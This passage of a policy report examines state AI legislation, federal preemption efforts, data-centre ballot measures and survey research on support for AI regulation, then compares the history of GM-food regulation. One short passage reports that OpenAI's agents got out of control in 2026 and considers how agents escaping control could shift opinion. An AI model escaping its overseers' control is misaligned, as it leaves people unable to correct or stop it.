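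The administration then tried to do part of the same thing without Congress. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome, and to consider withholding federal money for rural broadband from states that passed them. The order exempted laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own purchases of AI. In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to override state laws. Two attempts to override them through legislation had already failed by then, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New IFS Report on State AI Laws* (2026). The Commerce Department later described state AI laws as "onerous", according to AI Law Wiki.

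Voters don't seem to want state AI laws overridden. In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, half of likely voters wanted states to act on AI until Congress does, and 16% wanted to override state laws entirely (*The AI Safety Majority* gives the results by party). The wording favours the states, but 16% is very low for a policy that the White House has pursued for a year. *Patchwork or Consensus*, a memo from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, argues that the state laws themselves express a growing consensus among Americans about how to govern AI. That is a reasonable description of the laws, which do resemble each other, but it isn't independent evidence of what people want because it assumes that legislatures pass what the public asks for.

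Federal pressure may have had some effect. Brennen found that 29 states had passed AI laws by July 2026, down from 39 by the same date a year earlier, though the total number of laws fell only from 121 to 109. The threat to broadband money may not explain the drop in the number of states. States that had not yet acted stood to receive more on average than those that had, $921 million compared with $742 million. But once California acts, as is widely expected, the remaining states will average less, $780 million compared with $874 million. Brennen thinks the order may instead have steered legislators towards the subjects it exempts, where activity was heaviest.

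In 2026 Joe Nicola, a Republican state senator in Missouri, proposed a bill declaring that AI systems are not persons and requiring disclaimers on political advertisements made with AI. The bill demanded little of developers, because it would have made the user of an AI system responsible for any harm the system caused. Rural senators still worried that the state would lose its broadband money, which Nicola told reporters was the main source of opposition, according to Route Fifty's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026). The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI* (2026) reported that the White House had also intervened against Republican AI bills in Florida and Utah.

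Nicola negotiated with the White House and announced that its concerns had been met, according to MOScout's *Daily Update*, a newsletter on Missouri politics. The Senate approved the bill. In May the tech industry group NetChoice testified against the bill in a House committee, warning that it would create an "untenable regulatory and liability regime" (*Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, 2026). The committee voted the bill down, the local newspaper group Leader Publications reported.

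In Missouri, the state where the most people feared too little regulation, a mild bill from the governing party passed one chamber and died in committee in the other. The state passed one AI measure that year, a ban on AI therapy chatbots that the legal tracker Ungovr lists under House Bill 2372. The ban seems to have become law in July, when Governor Mike Kehoe signed a broad health bill. Quinn and Spoerre's *Missouri governor signs wide-ranging bipartisan healthcare bill into law* (2026) describes the bill's other provisions. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) reports that Rhode Island, the other state with no AI laws in Stanford HAI's count, also restricted therapy chatbots in 2026. Both states started with a use of AI that is easy to picture and few companies would defend.

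### Voting on data centres

Ballot measures remove two of the steps between distrust and law, because no politician has to take up the issue and no legislature has to pass it. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centres nearly everywhere, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

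Voters can reject a nearby data centre without opposing AI. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) gives the opponents' reasons as utility bills, water use and air pollution, and people have fought warehouses and power stations over similar concerns for decades. In 2026, Oklahoma passed a law requiring electricity companies to make large customers pay the costs they cause, Idaho limited the sources from which data centres can buy cooling water, and Washington and Maine cut back tax breaks. None of these laws regulates what an AI model may do.

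The measures also came from places where someone wanted to build a data centre and enough residents objected to force a vote. We would expect opponents to do well in such places, so 40 wins out of 41 is weak evidence of how the country as a whole would vote. Opposing a data centre also has little downside for most voters, since a company that loses in one town can build in another.

Distrust of AI could still have added to the margin. A survey of voters in the same town could test whether those who distrust AI companies were more likely to vote no, after allowing for how close they live to the site. Comparing the margins with those in votes on warehouses of similar size would also help. If the data centres lost by much more, something other than noise and water would have to explain it.

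The direct effect of these votes on frontier AI policy is small, because local limits on construction don't regulate models. They could matter indirectly by making computing power slower or more expensive to build, and by showing politicians that a campaign against AI companies can win. The second effect doesn't depend on why people voted as they did, because a candidate who sees 40 victories may not look closely at the reasons.

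AI companies can also use ballot initiatives. At the start of 2026, OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media were sponsoring rival California initiatives on chatbots and children, which they merged in January. An initiative that a company helps to write will presumably regulate it less strictly than one its critics write alone.

### Money and party in 2026

Leading the Future, a political action committee set up by the AI industry for the midterm elections, started in August 2025, well before most voters had a settled view on AI. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others promised it more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, an American group (not the British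 pollster Public First) that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

The choice of Bores suggests that the fund was aiming at legislators who write frontier AI bills more than at public opinion. Few voters choose a member of Congress because of a state law on safety protocols, but other legislators notice when a colleague becomes a target. If the fund meant to frighten them off, it failed in Illinois, where legislators passed their audit requirement the following year. It may have succeeded in states where nobody introduced a bill, but we would have no way of knowing.

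The outcome of any single race is weak evidence about AI, since voters choose candidates for many reasons and money can help or hurt a candidate whatever the advertisements are about. The data-centre votes, despite their faults, are therefore the clearest electoral evidence of 2026.

Democratic and Republican voters differ much less on AI regulation than on issues such as guns or abortion. In the fifty-state survey, 45% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans thought regulation would not go far enough. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute found more concern than excitement in both parties, by 61% to 14% among Democrats and 52% to 23% among Republicans.

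Legislators are more divided by party. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* reports that Democrats introduced 173 state AI bills in 2025 and Republicans 84, with only three from both parties. The laws that passed look less partisan, since Brennen finds that 32% of those in 2025 had sponsors from both parties. That share falls to 11% when only primary sponsors count, so the two sources probably differ partly because they define bipartisan sponsorship differently. Bills with sponsors from both parties are also more likely to pass.

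Early on, state AI regulation had broad support in both parties, even in fairly strict forms, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). The paper draws on a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022 and a study of four debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. AI was not yet associated with either party, so legislators could present a bill as a matter of insurance or hiring, depending on where the politics were friendliest, which the paper calls subsystem shopping. This became harder as AI became attached to subjects the parties already fought over, lobbyists became better organised, and debate moved from mild early measures to stronger ones.

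Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators contacted took part in the survey, about 2%, and they are probably more interested in AI policy than most. The case studies cover only bills that passed, where compromise was probably easiest. But the explanation fits what happened afterwards. Both parties passed laws on companion chatbots, which were presented to legislatures as a child safety issue. Only Democratic states passed laws on frontier models, which were presented as a question of regulating large companies.

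Frontier safety laws will therefore probably spread first among states that Democrats control, and polls will probably not help much in predicting which of those states will act next. Republican-controlled states also have many worried voters. Republican politicians in Florida, Utah and Missouri tried to respond to them in 2026, but the White House pushed back in all three states.

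## Whether individual distrust becomes political pressure

Legislators can respond only to distrust they know about. Experiments and surveys of individuals can show whether people who distrust AI want rules that restrict it, and whether they then do anything a politician would notice.

### Choosing between safety and innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to find out what kind of AI regulation people want. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries compared pairs of imaginary proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, had either governments or technology firms write the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally. Each person judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, picking one proposal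 from each pair and rating both from 1 to 7.

Because the proposals' other features vary at random, any difference in how often people choose safety and innovation proposals must come from the proposals' aim. People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but by about 3 points each.

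The 12.5-point gap makes the preference for safety look weaker than it was. In about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so nobody could express a preference between safety and innovation. If p is the share who chose safety in the other 57% of pairs, then

0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × p = 56.25%

which makes p about 61%. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to each country.

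| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | Gap in favour of safety | Share choosing safety over innovation in a direct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.5 | 22 points | 70% |
| Germany | 5.3 | 21 points | 68% |
| United States | 5.4 | 17 points | 65% |
| South Africa | 5.1 | 14 points | 62% |
| Brazil | 5.3 | 9 points | 58% |
| India | 4.8 | 3 points | 53% |
| China | 5.6 | 1 point | 51% |

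Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, yet they, like Indian respondents, had no statistically clear preference for safety over innovation. General support for regulation is therefore a poor measure of support for safety regulation. General worry is also a poor measure, since Germans had one of the strongest preferences for safety, although a far smaller share of Germans than of Brazilians told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI.

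The preference for safety was also fairly mild. A safety aim raised a proposal's rating by only about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, and on average people rated even the innovation proposals slightly favourably. People also chose the first proposal on the screen 55.8% of the time, so position mattered almost as much as whether a proposal aimed at safety. This order effect doesn't bias the result, because safety and innovation proposals came first equally often. It is probably partly due to inattention, since about four in ten respondents failed an attention check.

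Lundgren and Tallberg point out that the most popular combination (safety, governments, international rules) resembles the EU's AI Act, and the least popular (innovation, firms, national rules) resembles current American policy. Their US estimates imply that Americans would pick a proposal of the popular kind about 60% of the time and one of the unpopular kind about 40%, so American policy is far from what Americans chose in the experiment. But the proposals didn't mention trade-offs, and voters who chose safety might change their minds if it meant slower growth or a Chinese lead in AI.

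### Do elites want something different?

Politicians and senior officials tend to be well educated and well paid, so it matters whether people like them want the same things as everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The gap in favour of safety was 8.5 points smaller among the elite, but their preference for governments over technology firms as rule-makers was 8.6 points stronger.

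This comparison may partly reflect differences between countries, because it pools all seven samples. About 48% of the Indian respondents and 35% of the Chinese ones counted as having high incomes, against about 13% of Americans, Britons and Germans. The elite group must therefore include many people from India and China, the two countries whose respondents cared least about safety in this experiment. Chinese respondents also had by far the strongest preference for government rule-making. Comparing elites with other people within each country would show how much of the difference remains.

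People with high incomes agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation than people with low incomes, by about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale, and so did people with high education compared with people with little. If politicians resemble these high-income, highly educated respondents, they may be willing to regulate AI but still write laws that put more weight on innovation than most voters would.

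### Does distrust of AI companies matter?

The evidence conflicts on whether people who distrust AI companies want stricter rules for them. Lundgren and Tallberg used a regression to predict how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as an opportunity, after allowing for age, education, income, country and other attitudes. Trust in technology firms made no statistically significant difference. When the researchers instead predicted whether people agreed at all, those who trusted the firms were slightly more likely to agree.

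*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans who trusted AI companies less tended to be more supportive of slowing down AI and of banning some kinds of it, such as AI that is smarter than humans. The paper used the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 Americans, carried out between May and July 2023. One standard deviation more trust in AI companies went with 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing AI down and 0.11 less support for bans. A standard deviation measures how widely answers typically spread around the average.

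When Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk to the model, the link between company trust and support for slowing AI roughly halved, to −0.14, and the link with support for bans disappeared. Perceived risk was a much stronger predictor, at 0.49 for slowing and 0.59 for bans. This suggests that Americans who distrust AI companies want restrictions largely because they think AI is more dangerous. But people who fear AI may also come to distrust the companies that make it, and a single survey isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

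The studies disagree about trust even before any controls are added, so different control variables can't explain the disagreement. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, the correlation between trust in technology companies and support for regulation was 0.04. In AIMS, the correlation between trust in AI companies and support for slowing AI was −0.41.

The difference in wording is a better explanation. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation", and someone who trusts the companies can easily agree, perhaps expecting light rules that help the industry. The AIMS questions were about slowing or banning AI, which would cost the companies a lot of money.

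The surveys also asked about different kinds of trust. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in "technology companies", which could bring to mind a phone maker or an online shop. AIMS asked whether the creators of AI put safety over profits and whether they can control all current and future versions of it. Answering no to the question about control is close to saying that AI is dangerous, so a link with support for restrictions is not surprising.

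The choice of countries could also matter, because Lundgren and Tallberg's regression estimates one effect of trust for all seven countries, and positive links elsewhere could hide a negative one among Americans. In the same study, though, people who trusted technology companies less more strongly preferred governments as rule-makers, which fits the AIMS result. Distrust of companies probably leads people to want restrictions, and the question "does AI require regulation?" is too general to detect this effect. Asking the same people both sets of questions would settle this.

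The AIMS data also suggest that distrust of government doesn't stop Americans from wanting AI slowed down, even if they doubt that the government would do it well. Americans with little trust in government were more likely to support slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28). But people who distrust the government usually distrust AI companies as well, and when Bullock and colleagues compared Americans who had the same trust in AI and AI companies, those who trusted the government more wanted more restrictions.

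Studies also disagree about whether political views affect support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left–right ideology made no significant difference. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, modelled a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023 and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy was adequate. The results may differ because the German model used voting intention, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked about incomes, public ownership and welfare. People may follow their party on AI even when their economic views don't lead them to support or oppose regulation.

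### From opinion to action

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether political messages about AI lead people to act. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most read a short statement by a fictitious politician about automation and AI, which was either optimistic (new jobs and higher productivity), pessimistic (fewer jobs and worse working conditions) or a balance of the two. A control group of 3,304 read nothing. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene, and whether people would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

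| Message | Politicians should intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

The pessimistic message persuaded people that politicians should act, but it did not make them more willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less likely to mobilise, and they suggest that this is why politicians have said so little about it. That conclusion fits the optimistic and balanced messages, which modestly reduced willingness to sign, by around 3 points from a starting level of 45%. But a campaign against AI companies would sound more like the pessimistic message, and we can say only that this message brought no clear gain.

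Most of the fall came from people who had no settled view of AI. Reading a politician's argument may have made them more aware of how unsure they were. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, which draws on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that whether parties can exploit AI will depend on who the public thinks will win and lose from it. If many people don't yet know whether they will win or lose, a politician has little to offer them.

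The messages did little to change which policies people wanted. All three slightly raised support for regulating or breaking up big technology companies, the optimistic one about as much as the pessimistic one. A follow-up survey of 2,991 of the respondents about two months later found no remaining effect on whether people wanted politicians to intervene. With roughly 750 people per message, the survey would probably have detected the full 6.7-point effect but could easily have missed an effect half that size.

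For every 100 people surveyed, roughly 64 wanted politicians to intervene, 43 said they intended to sign a petition, and 3 signed one on Change.org. Part of the drop between intending and signing occurred because the survey company allowed the link only at the end of the questionnaire. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one. The researchers couldn't match signatures to messages, so the table shows effects on what people said they would do.

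### Is a petition like a vote?

The 3% is hard to interpret because signing a petition differs from voting. Voting is secret and takes no extra effort for someone who was going to vote anyway, so mild distrust of AI could change a person's vote without leading them to sign a petition. On the other hand, a signature reflects views on AI alone, while a vote combines them with views on every other issue.

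According to Battiston and colleagues, earlier research found that politicians who promised to protect workers gained less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was immigration or jobs moving abroad. This research tests voting more directly than a petition does, and it also suggests that AI is a weak issue for winning votes. But it concerns jobs, so it is weak evidence about voters who fear a catastrophe.

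Petitions are probably a better guide to how many people would write to a legislator or turn up at a hearing, and even a small number of people can have an effect. Battiston and colleagues calculate that if everyone behaved like their sample, the petitions would collect 6.8 million signatures in the US. This is far too optimistic, because nobody can survey every American and then give each of them a link, but even a small fraction of that number would be a large campaign.

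Persuading people and getting them to act may require different methods. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which paid participants talked to an AI system that tried to influence them. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and behaviour mainly among people who did. If the same holds for campaigns about AI, alarming news could make many more people worried without leading many more to act. Campaigners would then get more action by giving people who are already worried something specific to do.

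The risks a campaign emphasises also matter. In a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that the risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Messages about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, did worst in every demographic group. The paper argues that campaigns about everyday harms would create demand for broader rules on AI, but many US states have so far passed laws on chatbots without going further.

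### How politicians respond

There is less evidence about legislators than about voters, and most of it is old. Jacobson and colleagues sent their survey to US state legislators in late 2021. It followed up on a field experiment by two of the team, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, on how advocates influence state legislators on AI. Such experiments can show which arguments get a legislator's attention. To learn how legislators respond to distrustful voters, researchers would have to tell a random half of the legislators what people in their districts think about AI, then compare how the two halves vote.

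The follow-up survey did find that 65% of responding legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed about how to do it, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation, while most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Republicans also gave more weight than Democrats to the views of private companies and, by a smaller margin, to those of ordinary members of the public. A Republican legislator may therefore hear about distrust from voters and about the cost of regulation from companies, and take both seriously. The estimates of these differences are rough because only 129 legislators responded.

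Local officials' support for regulating AI grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Support rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Public concern also rose steeply in that period, but the officials may have been reacting to the technology itself rather than to voters. Most of them also expected to make no decisions about AI in the next few years, so they could support regulation without expecting to act on it.

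The timing of public and congressional attention to AI gives a little more evidence. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress. When the public tweeted more about AI, members of Congress tended to tweet more about it afterwards. This held for AI in general and for its economic side, but not for its ethical and social risks.

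This doesn't mean that Congress ignored the public's worries, since 28% of its tweets raised ethical questions, compared with only about 5% of the public's. People who tweeted about AI in 2018 were probably not typical voters, and many must have worked in technology. Schiff also cautions that the method offers only limited evidence of cause and effect.

### What the incidents of 2026 could change

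All this research was done before the public learned in 2026 that OpenAI's agents had got out of control. Lundgren and Tallberg expect preferences to change as people experience the effects of AI, and they compare AI to nuclear power, where prominent events have strongly affected opinion.

General support for regulation is already high, so an accident probably can't raise it very much. In one survey, average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.3 out of 7. Even if an accident convinced everyone who saw AI as an opportunity that it was a risk, the survey's regression suggests that the average would rise by no more than about 0.6 points. This assumes that perceived risk causes support for regulation, which the survey can't prove.

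The number of people who act could change much more. Unlike a three-paragraph message from a fictional politician, a real accident stays in the news for weeks and gives politicians a particular company to blame. It could also make safety, rather than jobs, the main reason people want AI regulated. If the petition experiment were repeated now with a message about agents escaping control, an increase in signatures would be better evidence of growing political pressure than another poll in which most people say AI needs rules.

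## Genetically modified crops and food

Scientists make genetically modified (GM) crops by altering a plant's genes in the laboratory, often by inserting a gene from another species so that the plant kills insects or survives a weedkiller. Seed companies offered much the same crops to American and European farmers in the mid-1990s. By 2014 the US had approved 115 GM crops for cultivation and the EU had approved one, according to *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015).

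Most people disliked GM food in both Europe and the United States, but only Europe adopted strict rules. In a 2002 survey by the Pew Research Center, 55% of Americans said that scientifically altered fruit and vegetables were bad, compared with 65% of Britons, 81% of Germans and 89% of the French. The stronger dislike in Europe seems to support the idea that distrust leads to strict rules, but majority dislike did not lead to them in the United States.

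### How Europe came to restrict GM food

In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE (mad cow disease), after ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe. That autumn the first large shipments of GM soybeans, which the EU had approved in April, arrived in Europe from the US, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary beans. GM food had made nobody ill, but Europeans had just learned that official assurances about food could be wrong.

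Shoppers bought GM food at first. From 1996 the British supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway sold a cheap tomato purée labelled as made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well. Then environmental groups campaigned against GM food, and newspapers took up the cause. No law required companies to remove GM ingredients, but Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, took them out of its own-brand products in 1998. Most of its larger competitors followed in 1999, along with several food manufacturers and some retailers in continental Europe.

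Governments acted at about the same time. The EU approved no new GM crop after October 1998, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients through the supply chain. EU law did not provide for such a halt, but it lasted because the European Commission, which could approve crops when governments were deadlocked, chose not to.

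The new rules applied from April 2004. A food must carry a label if GM material makes up more than 0.9% of any ingredient, even if the ingredient is an oil so refined that no altered DNA remains. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no label. In May 2004 the Commission ended the halt by authorising imports of a GM sweetcorn after ministers had failed to agree on it.

By then, the US, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel found that the halt had caused undue delay, and that six countries had banned approved crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not rule on whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could require labels. The ruling changed little in practice, since six countries still had bans in 2010.

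The EU eventually legalized such bans instead of ending them. In 2010 the Commission proposed letting each country decide for itself, but the proposal stalled until governments reached a deal in June 2014 (CMS, *Deadlock over GMO Cultivation Ends in European Council*, 2014). Under the resulting 2015 directive, a government can ban an approved crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without having to argue that it is dangerous. By January 2017, 19 countries had done so for all or part of their territory (CAP Reform, *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit*, 2017).

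Bans only partly explain why European farmers grow so little GM maize, the one GM crop available to them. Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, reports that eleven countries chose to keep cultivation legal, but only Spain and Portugal grew any in 2018, on about 121,000 hectares, or 0.06% of the world's GM area. Farmers in Romania, the Czech Republic and Slovakia had stopped voluntarily. The maize resists certain insects, so it is profitable only where those insects are a serious problem and there are buyers for the harvest.

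### How the US came to label it

American regulators decided they needed no new law. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would treat GM foods like any others and would not require a label merely because breeders had used genetic engineering. The Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency likewise applied existing laws on plant pests and pesticides. Farmers adopted the crops quickly, and by 2000 about half of the American soybean area was GM.

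In a 2001 ABC News poll, 93% of Americans said the government should require labels on genetically modified food. In a 2013 New York Times poll, 93% again said that foods containing GM ingredients should be labeled. Congress did not require labels until 2016.

The main reason is probably that few people cared very much. In 2013 William Hallman and colleagues at Rutgers University asked Americans what information they would like to see on food labels that wasn't already there, and only 7% mentioned genetic modification. When the researchers then asked directly whether GM food should carry a label, 73% said yes. Politicians could safely ignore the 73% because hardly any of those people would have raised the subject unprompted.

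Voters in California, Washington and Oregon rejected ballot measures that would have required labels on genetically modified food without action by Congress. A September 2012 poll found 61% of California voters in favour of that state's measure, Proposition 37. Opponents, mostly seed and food companies, then spent about $46 million arguing that it would raise grocery bills, around five times what supporters spent, and the measure got 48.6% of the vote. Similar measures lost narrowly in Washington in 2013 and by 837 votes in Oregon in 2014. Voters who support labels in principle may not want to pay for them, or may not trust a measure's wording.

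Although the ballot measures failed, the legislature of Vermont, a state of about 625,000 people, passed a labelling law in 2014 that took effect on 1 July 2016. Food companies sued and asked Congress to override state laws and leave labelling voluntary. The House of Representatives passed such a bill, but it stalled in the Senate in March 2016. General Mills and several other manufacturers then said they would label their products nationwide because making separate packages for Vermont was impractical.

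Congress passed a compromise that President Obama signed on 29 July 2016, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect. It replaced state labelling laws with a national disclosure requirement. Companies can comply by printing a code that shoppers must scan with a phone, and the law provides no fines, whereas Vermont could fine a company up to $1,000 a day for each product. The Department of Agriculture's rules, compulsory since 2022, allow up to 5% accidental GM material in an ingredient, while Vermont allowed 0.9% of the whole product. The rules also exempted highly refined sugar and oil, which are among the most common GM ingredients, but a federal appeals court ruled that exemption unlawful in October 2025.

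The US adopted a mandatory rule that the food industry had fought for years, but the rule was weak. Public opinion can't explain the timing, because the polls had hardly moved since 2001. In 2016, however, manufacturers faced a strict law in one state and the prospect of different laws in others, which made a weak federal law better for them than none. The companies now asking Congress to override state AI laws are in a similar position, and the GM case suggests they may have to accept some federal requirement in exchange.

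### Did opinion move first?

The Commission has tracked European views through Eurobarometer, its regular opinion survey. The table shows Eurobarometer's figures for support for GM food, as Ichim reports them, alongside the American labelling polls and the rules in force.

| Year | Europeans who support GM food | EU rules | Americans who want labels | US rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 50% | GM soybeans approved for import | | Existing food law |
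| 1999 | 39% | Approvals halted | | Existing food law |
| 2001–02 | 42% | Approvals halted | 93% | Existing food law |
| 2005 | 32% | Approvals resumed, strict labelling | | Existing food law |
| 2010 | 26% | Commission proposes national bans | | Existing food law |
| 2013 | | Proposal stalled | 93% | Existing food law |

European opinion had probably begun to worsen before the halt. In 1991, 74% of EU citizens agreed that genetic engineering research on plants was worthwhile and should be encouraged, according to *Revisiting GMOs*, a study of how consumers value GM rice. That figure isn't comparable with the later ones about food because the question was about research. But an index of Europeans' optimism about biotechnology fell steeply between 1991 and 1999. Support for GM food dropped 11 points between the 1996 and 1999 surveys, but the halt began between the two, so they can't show whether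 the drop came first.

Support fell most after the EU had acted. It dropped from 42% to 32% between 2002 and 2005, as the strict labelling rules came in, and kept falling until 2010. (*Revisiting GMOs* gives 27% for 2005, perhaps because it handles "don't know" answers differently.) Ten countries joined the EU in 2004, which could account for some of the drop. Strict rules clearly did not reassure people about the food. Governments may even have confirmed people's suspicion by treating GM food as needing special precautions, although people also never got used to GM products because they weren't in the shops.

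Trends after 2010 are harder to establish because the Eurobarometer series on GM food ended that year. Ichim argues that Europeans have become much more relaxed about GM food, citing surveys in which the share worried about GM ingredients fell from 63% in 2005 and 66% in 2010 to 27% in 2019. A change in the survey question may have exaggerated that fall. The 2019 survey seems to have asked people to pick their main concerns from a list, while earlier ones asked how worried they were about each. GM ingredients also kept roughly the same rank among food worries, at seventh of 14 in 2005, sixth of 17 in 2010 and eighth of 15 in 2019. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide*, a literature review, reports a much smaller fall in reluctance about GM food, from 66% in 2010 to 60% in 2019.

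The same problem affects Eurobarometer's environmental surveys. The share worried about GM farming fell from 30% in 2002 to 19% in 2011, while support for GM food was also falling. Someone could therefore have quoted an official EU survey to show either that Europeans were warming to GM crops or that they were turning against them.

### Voting without consequences

EU governments vote on every GM crop that a company wants to sell, so researchers can compare dozens of decisions by the same countries, which they can't do for AI policy. The European Food Safety Authority first gives a safety opinion. If the opinion is favourable, the Commission drafts an authorisation and national officials vote on it in a committee. Approval needs a qualified majority, which since 2014 has meant 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. If there is no qualified majority for or against, the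 proposal goes to a higher body, formerly the Council of ministers and now an appeal committee. If that body can't decide either, the Commission may authorise the crop itself.

Smart and colleagues collected the results of 61 committee votes and 57 higher-level votes on GM crops by EU governments between 2003 and 2015. The governments reached a qualified majority in favour once in committee and never at the higher level. Yet by 2015 the EU had approved 61 GM crops for import and processing, and the Commission had authorised almost all of them on its own.

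In October 2014, for example, governments voted on a Monsanto oilseed rape that tolerates weedkiller. It got 140 of the 352 weighted votes and needed 260. The Commission authorised it the following April, along with more than a dozen other GM products.

France and Italy abstained in at least 40% of the committee ballots. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, since approval needs a fixed share of all the votes, but a minister who abstains avoids both explaining why the EU's own scientists are wrong and voting yes in front of a hostile public. Livestock farmers get their imported feed anyway, and the Commission takes the blame. The 2017 vote on renewing the licence for GM maize was similar. The 19 countries that had banned GM maize in all or part of their territory held more than three-quarters of the EU's population, enough to reject the renewal together. There was no majority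 for or against, so at least some of them must not have voted against it.

The Commission has tried to escape this role by proposing to let countries ban the use of approved GM food and feed as well as cultivation, but the plan stalled in a dispute between the Commission and national governments, as EUobserver's *Commission and council dig in on GMO opt-outs* reports. The European Parliament has meanwhile passed non-binding objections to dozens of authorisations, according to *Thirty six objections and counting* by Greens/EFA, a party group that opposes GM crops.

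### What the statistical tests find

Mühlböck and Tosun (2018), in *Responsiveness to Different National Interests*, provide the most direct test of whether public opinion influenced the votes. They analysed every authorisation request the Council voted on between 2004 and 2014 and found that public opinion, party politics, and structural and sectoral interests all significantly affected how ministers voted. An earlier version of the work, described by Smart and colleagues, measured public fear of GM organisms, agriculture's share of employment, the organic share of farming, and the minister's party family. Governments with more fearful publics were less likely to vote yes, even after allowing for the other factors.

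This fits what Hagemann and colleagues found for Council votes in general. The study is also better evidence than anything available for AI, because it separates the effect of public opinion from the effects of farm interests and party. But opinion about GM food differs much more between countries than it changes within them over a decade, so the study effectively compares 28 countries, however many votes it includes. A large organic sector may also make the public more fearful, since organic farmers campaign against GM crops, and that would make the effects of the sector and of public opinion hard to separate.

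Smart and colleagues tested whether the same votes depended on what governments were voting on, for example maize or soybeans, insect resistance or weedkiller tolerance, food or cultivation. These differences mattered very little. At the higher level, a model based only on which country was voting had a pseudo-R² of 0.44, where 0 is no better than assuming that every country votes yes at the average rate and 1 is perfect prediction. Adding the crop's features and a time trend raised it only to 0.47. Austria voted against every authorisation, and the Netherlands voted for every one that reached the higher level. Ministers were evidently not weighing each crop's risks, which is what we would expect if they were responding to a fixed public mood or a fixed farm lobby.

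They also found that governments became slightly more likely to vote yes over the period, even though public support for GM food fell from 32% to 26% between 2005 and 2010. So opinion helps explain why Austria voted differently from the Netherlands, but it probably doesn't explain why Europe's votes changed over time.

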